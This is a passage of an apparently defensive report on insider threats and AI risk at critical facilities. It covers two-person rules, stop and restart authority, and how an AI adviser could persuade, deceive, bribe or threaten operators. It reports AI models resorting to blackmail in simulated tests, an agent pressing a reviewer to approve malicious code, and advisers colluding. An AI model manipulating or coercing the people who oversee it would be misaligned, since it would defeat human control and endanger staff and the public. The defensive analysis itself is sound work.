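The relaxation followed a consultation. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) counts 3,784 participants, but 86% of the answers came from individual pilots, so the agency also analysed a weighted group of 268. In that group, 81 thought the measure was effective and appropriate, and 165 did not. EASA warned that even these results might not represent the industry.

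Airlines objected mostly to the side effects. A flight attendant had to come in whenever a pilot went to the toilet, which led to what German airlines called the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Associated Press, 2017). Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of "Two in the Cockpit" Practice* summarises the Australian risk assessments, which found little deterrent effect and listed new risks. The attendant might distract the pilot, knock a switch or overreact to something harmless, and would be away from the cabin.

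EASA reinstated its recommendation mainly because a pilot left alone may fall ill. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) lists four serious events since 2012 in which one pilot was alone in the cockpit. EASA judges from experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines that the side effects do not outweigh the danger of a crew member being locked out. The recommendation is not mandatory, and an airline can still persuade its regulator that other measures are equally safe. The reversal is therefore decent evidence that a second person is worth having, though it does little to show that one would stop a pilot determined to crash.

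When one pilot leaves the cockpit, EASA accepts a flight attendant with more than a year's experience as the second person there. The attendant stays out of the pilots' seats, works the door and raises the alarm. They could let the captain back in but might not recognise a dangerous autopilot setting. A security guard who accompanies an operator round a waterworks could report a fight or a collapse, but not a wrong chemical dose. For each step, a facility should decide whether the second person must understand the work or only be present.

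The owner of a control room can also put a second set of shutdown controls elsewhere on the site, which isn't possible with a cockpit. Nuclear plants have these in case a fire drives the operators out, and they would be just as useful if one operator locked the others out.

### When half the unit cheats

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which operates nuclear missiles, had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It eventually suspected 92 officers, roughly half of the launch officers on the base, of cheating or of knowing about it and keeping quiet. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed their promotion depended on perfect scores. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

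Missile officers serve in pairs. With 92 suspects among about 190 officers, even random pairing would have put two suspects together in nearly a quarter of the crews. All of them had passed strict vetting. Cheating in a test is much less serious than misusing a weapon, and nobody suggested that these officers were disloyal. But they did not act as independent checks on the cheating, because they were all under the same pressure and each officer's silence made it easier for the others to stay silent.

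Something similar had happened among the guards at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target and how many attackers would come. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that recorded when they were hit. The contractor had earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such exercises. An owner who ties pay to drill results should expect the same temptation to cheat and have outsiders run at least some of the drills.

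### How the defences fail

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations. Most are warnings against assuming that insiders are only a problem elsewhere, that background checks work, that colleagues will report warning signs, or that staff follow the rules. The cases they collected show how each of the usual defences fails.

Vetting is the first safeguard against insiders, but it can miss people who are already disloyal. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed lie detector tests. More often, a person becomes a threat only after being vetted. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, long-serving employee of a Russian nuclear plant when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Belgium's nuclear regulator acknowledges this limit in *Aftercare Guidelines* (De Laet, 2024), which calls screening "only a snapshot".

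The regulator responds by evaluating people throughout their careers, most closely in positions where they could cause the most damage. Supervisors and colleagues look for changes such as money trouble, conflict at work, isolation or drinking. De Laet cautions that none of these proves anything, that privacy law limits what an employer may collect, and that employees who report a colleague should be able to expect that the colleague will get help as well as scrutiny. This caution is necessary when the risk is 1 in 1,000. Suppose an evaluation flags 90% of people who are about to become a threat and 5% of those who are not. In a staff of 80, it would flag about four people a year, and more than 98% of those flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason for a conversation or a temporary change of duties, but rarely for dismissal.

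Continued evaluation also fails when people notice a warning sign and don't report it. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years. Starting proceedings against an officer took a lot of work, his performance reports were all positive, and his superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, had worked at five American nuclear plants, including Peach Bottom and Three Mile Island. He talked to coworkers about holy war, and apparently none of them reported it. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague.

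The two-person rule is stronger because it does not depend on knowing who is dangerous, but it fails when both people are compromised. In 2004 robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers, by holding both managers' families hostage. (Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, and a court acquitted him.) In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to assassinate her. In one database of insider crimes, about 10% involved a conspiracy. If that share held in the example with 80 people, conspirators would act in roughly 0.8% of years, more than twice the figure calculated by assuming that insiders act independently. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat. RAND's idea of using shared authorisation as a defence against a persuasive AI system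 has the same weakness.

Coercion is hard to prevent, but a facility can make it less useful. If neither operator knows until the start of the shift who the other will be, a kidnapper who wants to coerce both has to hold more families. Each employee can also have a duress signal that brings help without alerting whoever is listening.

Separating duties means that no single job includes every step of a dangerous change. At a waterworks, one engineer might write a new program for the dosing controller, a second test it, and the shift supervisor load it with a physical key. This also catches honest mistakes. The separation usually fails gradually, as people keep their old access after changing jobs or borrow a password while covering for a vacancy. An owner short of staff will be tempted to give one reliable person every role, which gives that person more power than any manager intended. Guards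 need the same separation. Bunn and Sagan also cite a figure that guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Access logs mostly help after the event. They can deter someone who expects to be caught, but at Doel the records could not narrow down the suspects, and a badge reader records only who went through a door. Some insiders can also read the logs. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was being investigated. The people who run the control system should therefore not be able to view or edit the records of their own access. Somebody outside the crew should read those records regularly, because the logs won't deter staff who know that nobody checks them.

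All of these defences depend on staff taking them seriously. At one Russian institute, guards switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because work in the building next door set it off. Any thief on the staff would have known that Thursday was the best day to steal material. Bunn and Sagan recommend finding and abolishing pointless rules, since people who learn to ignore one rule will ignore others. They also recommend treating employees decently, which costs little. In the sabotage study, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

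Staff will hide a problem if reporting it would end their career, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Some insiders believe they are doing good. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers at the Ignalina nuclear plant to show that its security was poor. A plant that listens to complaints gives such people a better way to raise their concerns. None of this works on someone who is calm, patient and well liked, so owners still have to limit what one person can do alone.

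### Who may stop the plant, and who may start it

Limiting what one person can do conflicts with the main reason for having a crew. If an AI system has taken over the controls, the owner wants whoever notices first to be able to stop the equipment at once. Letting any one person do this also gives every insider a way to cause an outage. Requiring two people prevents most of those outages, but then one person who is asleep, unsure or compromised can block a necessary stop.

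Suppose each person on duty has a 10% chance of failing to act when the plant should stop, and the same 1 in 1,000 chance per year as before of becoming a threat.

| Who can stop the plant | Stop fails when needed | These people stop it maliciously in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two people | 1% | 0.2% |
| Two people, who must agree | 19% | 1 in a million |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 3 in a million |

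The last arrangement nearly matches the better of the other two on each count, but it needs another post, which means about five more people and $700,000 a year at the labour costs assumed earlier. The figures in all three rows depend on people failing independently, but three operators who fear the same manager may all hesitate.

Nuclear forces have faced an extreme version of this problem. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan as saying that American leaders demanded weapons from the military that would always work, even after a devastating attack, and that nobody would ever use without authority. He concluded that the military did this less well than people had known, but better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

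The choice is easier at most facilities because one of the two errors is usually much worse than the other. At a reactor, stopping is the safe option as long as cooling continues. If an operator shuts one down out of malice, the owner loses some production, and the grid can normally replace a single plant. Any licensed operator should therefore be able to shut a reactor down alone. The large bill at Doel came from a ruined turbine and months of repairs, and a prompt, ordinary shutdown would have cost far less.

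Shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, so an insider who could disconnect a whole region alone could kill people who depend on electric medical equipment at home. That step therefore needs two people, ideally in different buildings. One operator should still be able to do smaller things immediately, such as cutting off the AI software or switching a substation to manual control. A sensible limit on how much one person can disconnect is the amount of power that the grid's reserves can replace. If they can cover 1,000 megawatts, one person could disconnect up to that much in total, and anything more would need a colleague's agreement. The limit has to apply to the total because an insider could otherwise black out the region through a series of smaller disconnections.

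A hospital's oxygen supply leaves even less margin for error, because patients may survive only minutes without it. Nobody should be able to shut it off alone, except under a fire procedure that protects patients first. But one technician should be able to disconnect a faulty controller and switch to the reserve cylinders without asking anyone.

| Action | One person may | Two people must |
|---|---|---|
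| Power reactor | Shut it down | Restart it, or turn off emergency cooling |
| Chemical dosing at a waterworks | Stop the pump | Restart it, or raise the dose above a set limit |
| Regional grid | Disconnect the AI, or as much power as reserves can replace | Disconnect more than that, or reconnect the AI |
| Hospital oxygen | Switch to the reserve supply, or restore the flow | Cut off the supply |

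Emergency cooling is in the right-hand column because switching it off removes protection from the plant, even though the action is nominally a stop. The operators at Three Mile Island did this by mistake, and an insider could do it on purpose. Owners should sort actions by whether they leave the plant in a stable state, regardless of how the controls are labelled.

Restarting a facility should usually require stricter approval than shutting it down. Gruetzemacher's proposal that two people should approve any restart after an emergency shutdown suits a reactor, because keeping it off for another day is expensive but safe. At least one of the two should come from a different shift, so that a pair who stopped the plant for their own reasons can't also decide when it runs again. During a blackout, every hour of delay does harm, so a grid that uses this rule needs a list of reserve approvers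 whom the control room can reach without the public phone network. For oxygen, the rule should be reversed, so that two people have to agree before anyone cuts off the supply, but whoever is nearest can turn it back on.

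## What an AI system can do to the people on duty

Requiring two operators to agree to a dangerous step is a good defence against one disloyal colleague, but a weaker one against an AI system that can talk to both of them and may also supply the information they decide on. Such a system could try to argue staff into a harmful step, mislead them about the state of the plant, bribe them or threaten them. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in large experiments, though mostly on political opinions. There is much less evidence about bribes and threats from AI systems.

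### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

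The human experts had an incentive to try hard, since the top performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
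| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children competed with an AI to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

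The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An operator with an independent gauge is better able to do so, but only when the claim is about something the gauge measures.

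The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the shift caused by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation. This is more reassuring for elections than for control rooms, where an operator can open a valve in a minute and regretting it the next day may not undo the harm.

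### Covert influence

In a field experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks changed opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave one group a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had the openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

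Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring in a control room. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but operators might ask a plant's AI adviser about the pumps many times a shift, and their employer may require them to use it.

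In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal of promoting one choice, while others read cards that favoured the same choice. The model could change both what people believed and what they did, including with money. It had the most effect on financial decisions and the least on health, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*.

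How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so scanning an adviser's messages for manipulative language would be a poor way to measure its influence on a crew. Results also differed between subjects and countries, which is a reason to test an adviser on operators making their own kinds of decisions instead of relying on results about politics.

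Some writers doubt that any of this carries over to real life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of it outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks it may be hard to turn the ability into real influence. They are probably right about voters, who can ignore a message. But an AI adviser on an operator's screen already has the operator's attention, so the lack of visible effects on elections is weak evidence about control rooms.

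### From an opinion to a broken safety rule

Participants lost nothing by changing their opinion about housing policy, and at most £1 by donating. An operator who overrides a safety limit could lose a job or a licence, and could kill people, including colleagues. Political questions also tend to have reasonable arguments on both sides, while staff have usually learned and practised the answer to a question about emergency cooling. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A 13-point shift in opinion is therefore not an estimate of how many operators would open the wrong valve.

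However, an attacker may need only one success and can keep trying. Suppose that a conversation has just a 1 in 500 chance of getting an operator to break a serious rule, and that an AI adviser has one such conversation a month with each of 25 crew members. If nobody reported these conversations, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 45%:

1 − (499 ÷ 500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and the persuasion experiments don't provide a good way to estimate the real one. But it shows how a crew that is very hard to persuade on any given night could still be at risk over a year.

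### False information, payment and threats

An AI system that can falsify the information operators rely on may not need to persuade anyone to break a rule, because following the rule may itself cause harm. An operator who believes a tank is about to overflow will drain it and feel they have done their job. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back emergency cooling for much the same reason, although nobody was trying to deceive them. Of the ways an AI system could get a crew to act harmfully, false information has the best evidence behind it, because ordinary faults have already misled well-trained people.

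Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated settings that Anthropic reported on in 2025, though no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an agent tried to get a human reviewer to approve malicious code. The reviewer refused, but AISI thought that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

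Cases involving human insiders are a better guide to whether staff would give in to a bribe or a threat than the persuasion experiments, which did not test this. Aldrich Ames spied largely for money, and the Belfast bank managers gave in to threats against their families. An AI system would need funds or a credible threat to bribe or coerce staff, and payments leave records. But an employee who takes the money might never learn that an AI sent it.

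### The AI-box games

The best-known test of whether an AI could talk its way past a guard long predates today's models. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence in two private text conversations, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Each conversation lasted at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping the AI confined. *AI-Box Experiment*, a personal web page, lists five games in all, of which the AI player won three and the gatekeeper two. Other people later played the game with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper gave in, and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes one in which the AI player failed.

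These games are weak evidence because there were very few of them, the players kept the conversations secret, and releasing an imaginary AI harmed nobody. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and those people may not resemble the workers on a night shift. He himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules he wrote after the second game also make the gatekeeper's job different from an operator's. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and decide alone, without consulting real friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a test of the AI, the AI player makes up the result. A crew would be in a similar position if all its readings passed through one AI system. Other rules favour the gatekeeper, who can refuse without giving a reason and faces no real bribes or threats.

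Still, the games give good reason not to rely on one person's resolve. A facility's owner would learn much more from a version that Yudkowsky suggested but left to other people to run. In it, the AI player can talk secretly with each member of a committee, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not.

### Why a third signature may add almost nothing

RAND's hypothesis about persuasion and the two-person rule both rely partly on the idea that a crew is safer because an AI system would have to win over several people in a row. The earlier figure of one in a million for a given pair assumed that people turn independently, so it would be higher if winning over one person made the other easier to win over.

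A common cause can reach everyone at once. Suppose that a share β of all compromises happens this way and that the rest strike people independently. For n people who must all agree, each with a risk p:

Chance that all of them turn ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table uses the same yearly risk as before, p = 1 in 1,000, and assumes that a tenth of compromises have a common cause.

| People who must agree | All compromises independent | A tenth have a common cause |
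|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The second person still reduces the risk tenfold, but the third reduces the remaining risk by less than 1%, at the cost of another post. If the owner instead cut the common share from 10% to 1%, the risk for a pair would fall to about 1 in 90,000.

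Common causes matter less when each person is easy to persuade than in a reliable crew, where nearly all of the remaining risk comes from whatever its members share. In the earlier example of three people who each had an even chance of giving in, a common share of a tenth would raise the chance of persuading all three only from one in eight to about one in seven.

An AI adviser that the whole crew uses is a shared source of error. If its briefing is false, both operators start from the same mistake, and each takes the other's agreement as confirmation. The next shift will read a handover based on the same briefing, and the manager who authorises the step and the engineer who advises by phone may be using the adviser too. A bad software update would have the same effect as a hostile system, though a hostile system could also tell each person a slightly different story that supported the others.

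Automation bias makes having people check the adviser separately less useful than an owner might hope. If two operators did as well as the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study and judged independently, they would still both be wrong in about 30% of the cases where the adviser was wrong.

The share of a tenth is an assumption, and it could be much higher if everybody uses the same adviser. If it were a half, the risk for a pair would be 1 in 2,000, hardly better than for one person. A second adviser from another developer might help, but a plain gauge is more dependable, because the two advisers could find a way to communicate, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did.

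### Warnings and shorter messages

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a short warning protects people from AI persuasion. Before a conversation about politics with an AI, some participants read that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about half. It did not noticeably reduce trust in AI in general, which matters to a facility owner who wants staff to keep using a helpful tool.

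*Just the Facts* (2026) found less benefit from a similar warning. In that study, an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. Most questions in a control room are about facts, such as whether a valve is open. Owners should give a warning because it takes almost no effort, but they shouldn't count on it to halve the risk.

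Some evidence also supports limiting how much an adviser writes. In the debating experiment, holding AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, but it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that wrote about half as much very probably kept at least half of its effect. A plant could reasonably require its adviser to answer in a line or two and name an instrument that the operator can check.

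### Defences that do not depend on winning the argument

The persuasion experiments did not test the defences below, so the case for them here rests on how they work and on experience with people who deceive others.

Operators can guard against false instructions by calling back. After an unusual request, the operator ends the conversation and phones the person it supposedly came from, using a number on a printed list and a line separate from the plant's network. This works even against a good imitation of a manager's voice. It fails if the real manager has read the same false briefing, so whoever answers needs another source of information. At the waterworks, the crew has 70 minutes to spare in a chemical overdose, which is enough time for a five-minute call. The operator should still be able to stop the pump without calling anyone.

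A fixed rule that operators can't waive lets them refuse an AI system without rebutting its argument, even if they find it convincing. The AI models in the debating experiment made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone on a night shift could look up. But a rule can be wrong for the situation, as the one about the pressurizer was at Three Mile Island. Owners should reserve such rules for steps where waiting is safe, such as restarting a pump or reconnecting an AI system, and nobody should be able to change them during a shift.

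Giving each person different information reduces the common share. The separate diagnoses that guard against human error would also help, if only one operator uses the AI adviser and the other works from wired gauges, paper records and a hand sample. This arrangement is cheaper than a third post and, by the calculation above, does more good. However, an operator who disagrees with both a colleague and the AI adviser may give way, so the one with the gauges should be able to block a dangerous step without having to prove the adviser wrong.

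For the few steps that could cause grave harm, the crew can also make the final decision without an AI adviser. The adviser may help find a fault and list the options, but the operators then turn the adviser off and decide from their own instruments. They lose some useful help, and a false briefing may still influence them. The method also takes time, so it suits reconnecting part of a grid better than responding to a sudden fault.

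Protecting staff who report pressure may be the most valuable of these defences, because an AI system that tries to persuade people risks exposure only if somebody reports it. In the earlier example, each conversation had a 1 in 500 chance of success. Suppose staff report 1 conversation in 20, and the owner shuts the adviser down after the first report. The chance that the adviser succeeds before then is about 4%. If staff are afraid and report 1 conversation in 1,000, the chance rises to about 67%.

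An employee who has already taken money or shared a password has the most to fear from reporting it and probably knows the most. The owner should promise in writing that people who come forward early will keep their pay during the investigation, and should offer help to anyone whose family is under threat. Reports need to go to a named person in a way the AI system cannot monitor, such as a face-to-face conversation.

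Owners can test most of these defences during ordinary drills. An observer hands an operator a card with a plausible but improper request and records whether the operator refuses, calls back or complies. Owners should not punish operators who comply, because that would teach their colleagues to keep quiet about real requests.
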